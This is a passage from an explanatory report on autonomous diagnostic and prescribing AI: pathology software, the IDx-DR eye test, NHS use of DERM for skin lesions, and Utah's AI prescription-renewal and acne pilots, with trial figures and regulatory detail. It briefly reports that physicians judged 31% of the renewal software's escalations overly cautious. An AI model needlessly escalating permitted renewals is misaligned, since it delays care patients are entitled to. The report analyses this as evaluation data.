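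The 95% figure depends on the pathologist and the software making different mistakes. Some benign tissue looks so much like cancer that both mistake it for cancer, and a second person looking at the same image may add little. Extra stains, a new sample or a specialist in that type of tumour would help more. This matters most for rare cancers like the one in Monk's diagnosis, because a larger share of positive results are false and a general pathologist will have seen few real examples.

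### Compared with missed meningitis

The two errors differ on all four of the properties that make an error dangerous.

| | Missed meningitis | False cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or lasting disability | Serious illness, lasting damage and sometimes death |
| Speed | Hours | Usually days or weeks before treatment starts |
| Can it be undone? | Often not, even with later treatment | Yes before treatment, only partly afterwards |
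| Will a later step catch it? | Unlikely once the family feels reassured | Unlikely unless someone examines the tissue again |

Severity and the last row give little reason to treat a false cancer diagnosis differently from missed meningitis. Cancer care involves more professionals and appointments, but if those professionals all rely on one report, the patient has little more protection than a family whose app has wrongly reassured them. The main difference is that missed meningitis does harm for as long as nobody acts, whereas the physical harm from a false cancer diagnosis begins with treatment. A clinic can therefore place a check immediately before treatment and know that it comes in time.

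Reviewing the diagnosis before treatment therefore has little downside here. In the example of the 10,000 biopsies, a one-day wait for the 1,040 people flagged would spare about 85 of them a false diagnosis. For most solid tumours, one more day makes no measurable difference to the outcome. The scarcity of pathologists is a fair objection to a second human reading of every slide, but a weaker one to a second reading for patients about to start chemotherapy, since they are far fewer than the patients who have biopsies. Software should not be able to start chemotherapy on its own diagnosis, however accurate it is on average.

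### Missed cancers and urgent treatment

Clinicians who reviewed only the positive results would not find the cancers the software missed. In the example, the software misses 50 cancers among the 8,960 biopsies it calls benign. Reading all of those at ten minutes each would take about 1,490 hours, or about 31 hours for each missed cancer found by a reader who catches 95%. That is about 15 times as long as correcting a false cancer diagnosis takes, but it is still little time to spend to find a cancer while it may be curable.

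Pathologists miss cancers too, and software can help them. In the English prostate study, a second reading by AI led pathologists to change the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and the change could have affected treatment for five. AI assistance can also increase false alarms. In the Galen trial, pathologists' sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% with the software's help, but their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

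A mistaken benign report can end the search for cancer, but the harm usually develops over months, so a pathologist who reads the slide within a few days of the software's report can still call the patient back in time. Retrospective review may therefore be enough for benign results, if it covers every case and somebody makes sure the patient returns. The German researchers went further and modelled a screening programme in which nobody would read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than readers working without AI. But this was a calculation from past results, and women in a screening programme come back for another scan, while a patient with a benign biopsy may not return.

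Follow-up can fail even when the laboratory has done its job. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *A Harrowing Cancer Journey during Pregnancy Follows a Delayed Diagnosis* describes a woman whose laboratory report recommended a biopsy, but her doctor probably never turned to the second page. She became pregnant before she was diagnosed and had chemotherapy and surgery during the pregnancy. Software that tracked unread recommendations could have prevented the delay without making a diagnosis. It could also have alerted Monk's doctors to her clear result.

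A few cancers are too urgent for a slow review. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, can cause fatal bleeding within days, so doctors start the first drug as soon as they suspect the disease, before genetic tests confirm it. Software that detects signs of this leukaemia in a blood sample should alert a haematologist at once, without waiting for a pathologist's approval. The haematologist can then examine the sample and decide on treatment within the hour.

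## Eye and skin tests that run without a clinician reading each result

Two AI tests already give some patients an all-clear without a clinician looking at their images. IDx-DR screens Americans with diabetes for eye disease, and DERM sorts suspicious skin lesions in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They are the strongest counterexamples to a complete ban on autonomous diagnosis. Patients whom either test flags go to a specialist, so a false positive does not lead directly to treatment. Each test can only rule out disease on its own, but ruling out disease is the decision that most needs a clinician when a child has a fever.

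### How the eye test works

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

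IDx-DR brings the test to the family doctor's office. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, as Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA’s first ever clearance* (2018) notes. The test has four steps:

1. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the area of sharpest vision.
2. Within seconds, the software checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If the pictures are too poor after three attempts, staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and try again.
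3. Separate detectors pick out known signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
4. Another algorithm combines these findings into one result for the patient.

According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software reports either "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If it can't produce a result, the FDA's conditions, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, call for an immediate retest or a referral.

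The threshold follows existing practice, in which American ophthalmologists advise people with no or mild retinopathy to come back in a year and people with anything worse to be evaluated for treatment. A patient with a correct negative result therefore gets the advice an eye doctor would have given. The family doctor may not be able to judge the photographs, so the diagnosis is autonomous even though a physician delivers it.

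### The trial behind the authorisation

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had known retinopathy or symptoms. The staff who ran the test had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. An expert photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and a scan that shows swelling. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the software's result.

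For 819 patients, both the software and the specialists reached a result:

| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), adjusted because the researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The software could use the images of 96.1% of the patients the specialists had graded.

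About 1 in 23 patients with a negative result had the disease, but most of these missed cases did not threaten the patient's sight. The specialists' photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy in 38 patients, and the software flagged 37 of them. When the researchers also counted swelling visible only on the scan, it flagged 47 of 51. It found all 16 patients with the most advanced form.

The sensitivity result is less firm than it looks. The paper says the system exceeded its 85% target, but the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and the confidence interval extends below 85%. Forty patients also lacked a complete specialist grading, and if the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%. IDx, which made the test, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder and director of the company. To limit the company's influence, a contractor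 locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

A human reader might not have done better. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. Those studies had different patients, so they can't show that the software is better, but they give little reason to think that an eye doctor would have caught most of the 25 misses.

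### Why a miss in the eye test is tolerable

A patient whose disease is missed should have another test a year later. If the two tests failed independently, only 1.6% of people with the disease would get a false all-clear twice. The actual figure could be higher, because whatever hid the damage the first time may hide it again, or lower, because the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse.

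The test also reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined. If half of patients go to an eye clinic that never misses a case, the clinic finds 50 of every 100 cases. The software would find as many if 57% of patients took its test, which is much easier to achieve during a visit they are already making. But the patients it flags must still see an eye doctor, and some won't go.

A negative result covers only one disease. In the trial, the software gave negative results to 6 of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and to 13 of the 26 with signs that can accompany macular degeneration. Under the FDA's conditions, patients should therefore not rely on the test to detect any other disease, and they still need glaucoma checks. A patient told only that the eye test was fine may skip those checks.

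Responsibility for errors is divided. Under the FDA's conditions, physicians should review the result and advise the patient, so a doctor who fails to pass on a referral can be at fault. That reasoning doesn't apply when the AI misreads a photograph, because the doctor never had to interpret it. The American Medical Association's 2019 policy, which doesn't bind the courts, is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses. IDx has said that it carries malpractice insurance.

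The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a later version with the same use. The federal rule for this kind of software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, was still in force in August 2026. It requires clinical testing under realistic conditions, operator training, and a protocol defining which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label must warn that the test gives only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up is critical. The rule does not require the maker to find out how many people cleared by the test later turn out to have retinopathy.

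### How DERM sorts skin lesions

British dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of the urgent patients have it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that 120,000 of more than 650,000 urgent patients in 2023/24 did not get an answer within the 28-day standard.

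DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is meant to take some of the harmless lesions out of this queue. A family doctor refers the patient to an imaging clinic, where trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone. A dermoscopic lens on the phone magnifies the lesion and shows structures the naked eye can't see. Staff also record the patient's medical history, but DERM analyses only the pictures, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022).

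The software then names the most likely type of lesion. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM chooses the most dangerous. The patient's next step depends on the result:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Cancer or pre-cancer | An NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do |
| Benign | The patient leaves the urgent pathway, with advice to watch the lesion and return if it changes |
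| Unsuitable for DERM | A dermatologist assesses the lesion |

A clinic can have a dermatologist check DERM's benign results before discharge, a form of prior review that the NHS calls a "second read". If the clinic uses DERM autonomously, adults with a suitable lesion that DERM classifies as benign can be discharged without this check. NICE and NHS England exclude patients with black or brown skin from autonomous use, so these patients should always have a second read.

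About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are under a nail, on a palm or on a sole. Patients with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer can go straight to a dermatologist. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of all cases. The software has a European class III certificate, the highest class.

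### How many cancers DERM misses

In Skin Analytics' data from NHS clinics, DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. The data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed with a recent version of the software and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. NICE gives no confidence interval for melanoma. If about 3% of those 27,747 lesions were melanomas, as in two of the clinics, the interval would be about 93% to 96%, accounting only for chance.

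In their independent assessment for NICE, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) also found a sensitivity near 95% for melanoma, using company data from two centres. They point out that lesions a dermatologist judged harmless usually weren't biopsied. A melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would therefore count as a correct all-clear, which adds to the uncertainty from chance.

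Walton and colleagues also estimated what would happen if DERM discharged patients alone. For every 1,000 suitable lesions, the results would be roughly these:

| | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Referred to a dermatologist | 477 |
| Discharged correctly | 515 |
| Discharged with a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 2 |
| Discharged with another cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma | 6 |

Squamous cell carcinoma can spread to other organs, while basal cell carcinoma grows slowly and rarely spreads. About 1 in 260 discharged lesions would be melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. If all NHS clinics used DERM alone for three-quarters of their combined 650,000 urgent patients, nearly 1,000 people a year would be sent home with one of these two cancers.

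Dermatologists miss cancers too, so the comparison with them matters more than the total. Two studies tested both on the same lesions:

| Study | Sensitivity of DERM | Sensitivity of dermatologists | Specificity of DERM | Specificity of dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, dermatologists saw images | 94.0% (84.7% to 98.1%) | 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%) | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003, dermatologists saw patients | 96.0% (92.6% to 98.0%) | 93.8% (90.0% to 96.3%) | 45.0% | 77.4% |

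These figures are for all skin cancers. The first study's percentages correspond to four misses by DERM and two by dermatologists among 67 cancers, far too few to tell which is better. Neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but that doesn't show that it is as good.

Comparing negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who don't have the disease, is more flattering to DERM, but this measure is higher when the disease is rarer. It was 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, according to *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024). *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* makes the same kind of comparison, with dermatologists' results pooled from other studies. A test with a sensitivity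 of 95% and a specificity of 65% would score 99.8% if 3% of lesions were melanomas and 98.7% if 15% were. A gap of one percentage point could therefore come entirely from differences between the patients.

### NICE's change of mind

In August 2024, NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS could use DERM. In May 2025, the final guidance allowed clinics to use DERM for three years while its maker collects more evidence.

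The committee's decision was reversed on procedural grounds. After objections, a panel examined whether the committee had followed NICE's rules for early assessments, which require it to weigh likely benefits against risks and consider whether safeguards could make early use safe. The panel decided that the committee had not followed these rules and would have recommended DERM if it had. The panel relied on the committee's own findings that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist and could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists.

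NICE attached several conditions:

- A health professional reviews lesions on black or brown skin.
- Clinics monitor DERM's performance regularly.
- Clinics add other safeguards when necessary, such as a second read for more patients.
- The company confirms each year that it is collecting the evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't.

NHS England also says that patients must give informed consent. It suggests that a new site consider starting with second reads and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Starting with second reads is a reasonable way to check whether staff take good photographs and exclude the right lesions. But it can't show how often DERM misses melanomas, because a clinic would expect only about two missed melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas in its first 500 second reads.

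According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, 25 NHS partners now use DERM. NICE reviewed its guidance on the software in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. But it also revised its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, so its next decision no longer requires a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists. This is unfortunate, because the best such comparison so far includes only 67 cancers.

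### Dermatologists' objections

Walton and colleagues found "very substantial resistance", particularly among clinicians, to using DERM without any dermatologist assessing the lesion. One reason besides accuracy is that a dermatologist who sees the patient can check the rest of the skin and may find a melanoma nobody had noticed. The experts who told NICE this also said that clinics currently have no time for full-body checks, so this benefit is mostly lost already.

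Another objection is that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer. A dermatologist might diagnose a painful inflammatory disease at the first appointment, but a patient whom DERM discharges may have to join the non-urgent queue to find out what is wrong. NICE accepts that this could delay care and might move work between queues instead of reducing it, and it wants data on both.

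Some clinicians also fear that DERM will lead to more biopsies, because it labels many harmless lesions as dangerous. Its low specificity in DERM-003 supports this concern, but it did as well as remote dermatologists in DERM-005, and the company's own modelling predicts fewer biopsies.

There is very little evidence of how accurate DERM is on darker skin. In one of the studies that Walton and colleagues reviewed, 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM correctly referred it, but one case is too few to estimate its sensitivity. Skin Analytics replies that clinicians are also less accurate on darker skin, so these patients already wait too long. That is a good reason to improve their care, but it doesn't show that DERM would. The second read that NICE insists on adds little work, because the company estimates that it affects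 only 2% to 4% of patients.

Skin Analytics' main reply concerns waiting times. Its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) reported that 11% of urgent patients, or 17,454 people in one quarter, had waited more than four weeks for a first assessment. A comment in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* likewise argues that consultants take too long to train, so AI should exclude harmless lesions before a consultant spends time on them. A shorter queue would also help the patients in it who have cancer. The association's president has since welcomed innovation, while its public site, Skin Health Info, warns that AI must not worsen existing pressures or inequalities.

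### Five conditions for autonomous screening

Regulators did not write a common rule for the two tests, but similar features made it reasonable to let them work alone. Skin cancer discharge has some of these features less fully:

| Feature | Eye screening | Skin cancer discharge |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow question | Is the retinopathy more than mild? | Is this lesion cancer or pre-cancer? |
| Standard images | One camera model, and software that rejects poor pictures | Smartphone with a dermoscopic lens; about a quarter of lesions are unsuitable |
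| A fixed threshold for referral | Locked before the trial and matched to a guideline | Fixed within each version, but different between versions |
| Another chance to catch a miss | A new test after 12 months | Advice to return if the lesion changes |
| Monitoring after launch | Controls on software changes | Three years of evidence collection, under NICE's supervision |

The eye and skin tests answer about equally narrow questions, but their patients differ. The people in the eye trial had no symptoms and came because they had diabetes, whereas every patient in the urgent skin pathway is there because a doctor suspected cancer. When an eye test misses a case, the patient often would not have been examined at all without it, but most of the patients DERM assesses would otherwise have had a dermatologist's opinion.

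Images and thresholds are slightly less consistent in skin tests than in eye tests. In DERM-003, accuracy varied with the phone model. The company adjusted the algorithm during another study to improve specificity. It told Walton and colleagues that clinics now use a newer version with different thresholds from those in the published studies, so the published figures may not describe the current version.

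The tests differ most in what happens after a miss. Every patient cleared by the eye test gets a date for the next one, while DERM's patients come back only if they notice a change and take it seriously, despite having just heard that the lesion is benign. In DERM-003, 15% of the lesions were on the back, where people can't easily watch them. Missing a melanoma is also more dangerous than missing moderate retinopathy, because a melanoma can spread and kill if it isn't removed in time.

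Missing follow-up also weakens monitoring. Skin Analytics gives clinics a discount for sharing biopsy results, but these come mostly from patients whom DERM referred, so they are much better for identifying false alarms than missed cancers. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM, but clinics that stop second reads have no clinician checking benign results. The plan also lists the national cancer registry as a possible data source. Matching every discharged patient against the registry a year or two later would be the best way to count missed melanomas, and NICE could require this.

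### The price of a second read

Until that count exists, the case for having a dermatologist review each benign result depends on how much time and money the reviews take. Skin Analytics estimates that for a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals, second reads take up about 900 dermatologist appointments and cost £60,000 more than autonomous use.

About 7,500 of those referrals would be suitable for DERM. Walton and colleagues estimate that it would discharge about 15 people with a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma and 45 with other cancers. According to NICE, they also estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. It would then catch roughly 60% of the missed cancers, including 9 melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas and 27 others. This would take about 100 appointments and £6,700 for each melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma found.

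Most of the extra appointments arise because second readers are cautious. In two NHS hospitals, they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's benign results. None of the lesions that the newer of two versions classified as benign turned out to be malignant, although the company's larger dataset does include such misses. The extra appointments use slots needed by a queue in which about 6% of patients have cancer, so 900 extra visits could make around 50 people with cancer wait longer. But waiting a few weeks usually does less harm than a false all-clear, because those patients still have an appointment.

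On these rough numbers, second reads are worth keeping for now. They need not delay anyone, since a retrospective review within a few days should be soon enough, as with benign biopsy reports. A clinic that can't spare specialists' time for this could instead book every discharged patient for a second photograph after about three months. Trained staff could take the photograph, and patients would no longer have to spot the change themselves.

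## Utah's pilots: AI that renews prescriptions and treats acne

The eye and skin tests clear patients or refer them to a specialist, but they don't treat anyone. Utah has gone further by authorising three companies to let software renew prescriptions, and a fourth to let software diagnose acne and start treatment. Physicians check every case at first, then fewer if the results are good.

### How Utah waives its rules

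Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which set a state rule aside for one company and one use of AI. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

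The office is less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is more severe and harder to undo. Severity and irreversibility are two of the four properties that make an error dangerous. So far, the office has excluded controlled substances, emergencies and unstable patients from the pilots.

Utah signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Under the agreement, the state will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. The state also will not discipline a physician for relying on the software as the named prescriber, if the physician has no direct contact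 with the patient. A physician's name on one of these prescriptions therefore doesn't show that the physician reviewed the case.

Patients who are harmed can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's later acne agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start.

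### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a drug or change a dose. Dinsmore gives the price as $4 per renewal. The process has six steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. If it can't, it turns her away.
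3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah physician takes over.
4. The software interviews her about the drug and her health.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI system issued the renewal, fills it or refers it to a Doctronic physician.

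The interview has eight parts. The questions below are invented, for a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure:

| Part | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Medication | Do you take one 10 mg tablet a day? |
| Reason for taking it | Did your doctor prescribe it for blood pressure? |
| Effect | What were your last few readings? |
| Side effects | Have you had a cough, dizziness or swollen lips? |
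| Other drugs | Do you take ibuprofen or potassium supplements? |
| Changes in health | Have you been in hospital, and when did you last have a kidney test? |
| Allergies | Have you had any new reactions? |
| Symptoms | Do you have headaches or chest pain? |

The software must escalate a case if it falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

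The AI may well ask more questions than a busy doctor would, but apart from the photograph and the Surescripts record, all its information comes from the patient, who may not know that her kidneys have got worse since her last prescription. The Surescripts record lists the drugs she has received, but a full medical record would also include test results, new diagnoses and the reason a doctor stopped a drug.

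The original prescriber may not notice a mistake either. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic doesn't tell that doctor about the renewal and leaves it to patients to do so. The renewal does appear in Surescripts, but the doctor has to look for it. A doctor who prescribed only three months of tablets so as to see the patient again may assume that the patient stopped taking them.

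Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telemedicine visits, co-written by the company's chief executive, Matt Pavelle. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the software better in 36.1% of cases. These results are good, but they come from new complaints, whereas the main risk in a renewal is missing a reason to stop the drug. They also show that software and clinicians can choose the same treatment while disagreeing about the illness, which is a problem for anyone checking the acne pilot.

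### Three phases of review

The Doctronic agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Prior review of every renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Retrospective review of every renewal |
| Three | All later patients | Sampled review of 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the pilot differ on how many prescriptions physicians must check in advance. The signed agreement counts 250 patients across the whole pilot, while Dinsmore describes 250 renewals in each drug class. They differ because the rules changed, as the office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list,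 physicians will check 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

The change fixes a weakness because, if blood thinners made up 5% of requests, the original 250 would have included only 12 or 13 requests for them. Even with no errors in so few requests, the true error rate could be as high as about 20%.

Rare harms are still hard to detect. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, a batch of 250 would have a 78% chance of containing no such case, and a batch of 1,250 would have a 29% chance.

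The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set one for Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs. Legion's software must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Setting the pass mark in advance prevents a company from arguing later that a disappointing figure was good enough.

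Software updates are another problem. Doctronic's proposal describes using clinical outcomes to further train the software, so the version used in phase three may differ from the one physicians checked in phase one. The federal rule for the American eye test guards against this, and Utah could get similar protection by returning a drug group to prior review after any major update.

The office's own draft legislation counts only prior review as meaningful, and by that standard phases two and three have none.

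### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board warned that without this decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

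The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The two agencies added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board was welcome to examine the data with them.

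That is a good answer for phase one, but most of the opposition concerns the later phases. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, acknowledged the current reviews but still objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal. It argued that a refill request can be when somebody notices that an illness is getting worse or that the drug is causing a complication. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that physicians would be less involved as the phases advance. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

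The board's account of renewals matches good practice more closely than ordinary practice. In its May memorandum, the office noted that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

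Emergency refills also weaken the case for ending prior review quickly. A patient who has run out of tablets can often get a month's supply while she waits for a physician to review her request, so the main drawback of prior review is the time it takes the physician.

Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group on AI that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals.

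### What the first phase found

In May the state published results from roughly the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It escalated the other 28%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that quotes the state's report, adds that physicians found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. It also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians agreed.

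The 91% and the 97% fit together if two physicians judged each recommendation and the lower figure counts their individual judgements. On that reading, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Both agreed | 612 |
| Renew | One agreed and one disagreed | 86 |
| Renew | Both disagreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
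| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The two physicians would then agree with each other on 88% of the recommended renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, similarly claims that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with one another. So most of the disagreements were probably matters of judgement. The 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved are more worrying. In phase three, the software would send them to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include about two of them.

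The disagreements seem to have been mild. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in its update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

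All these figures call for caution, partly because the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare. Even if it had been a full batch of 250 requests, with 180 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, who were judging their company's product. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which should include checking the reported data against the original cases.

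The office had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it plans to measure most outcomes in later phases. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those patients went without their medicines because they couldn't get a renewal, and the pilot hasn't yet shown that it helps them.

When Fierce Healthcare reported on the results, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term ran until October 2026, and continuing it after that required a new decision from the office.

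### Different rules for different drugs

The agreement originally listed 192 drugs, from vitamin D and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office consulted clinical experts and proposed stricter rules for some of them in the May memorandum:

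| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Screening questions before each refill, a first refill of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year, and current laboratory results on file |
| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No renewal by the software alone |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
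| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

For drugs that prevent clots, the software would ask patients about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stools, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned operations. If a patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician.

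These rules in effect create risk tiers within a single product, and the tiers match fairly well how quickly an error can cause harm and how easily it can be detected. Flecainide can cause a fatal heart rhythm in someone with a damaged heart, so there may be no time to correct a mistake. Bleeding can also kill quickly, but it often gives warning signs that a patient can report. Chlorthalidone can disturb the salts in the blood without causing symptoms at first, so the patient needs a blood test because an interview would miss the problem.

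But the tiers have gaps. Ticagrelor is on the drug list and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, but the office did not name it among the drugs that need extra screening. Requiring extra screening for the whole class would be safer than naming individual drugs.

The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or give the patient a free telemedicine visit before renewing any prescription. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients decline. One reason was that a requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could take the free visit, so only people who refused both options would lose access.

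The drug list doesn't support the office's other reason, which was that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes metformin and several statins, and in the same memorandum the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

How much review is worthwhile depends on the drug. Based on the phase-one figures, a physician has to read about 33 recommended renewals to stop one that two physicians would reject. At three minutes each, that takes about 100 minutes. That time is well worth it to prevent a major bleed, but not to prevent another month of an unnecessary antihistamine, which a physician could cancel in a retrospective review anyway. Antihistamines could therefore move to phase two once they meet a stated pass mark, while blood thinners should stay in phase one much longer.

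### Acne, from diagnosis to prescription

In October 2026, Utah authorised its first pilot in which AI writes a patient's initial prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health's software assesses the patient's skin, decides whether the problem is acne, grades its severity and chooses a treatment. The service starts at $4.99 a month. Some patients are already receiving prescriptions, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

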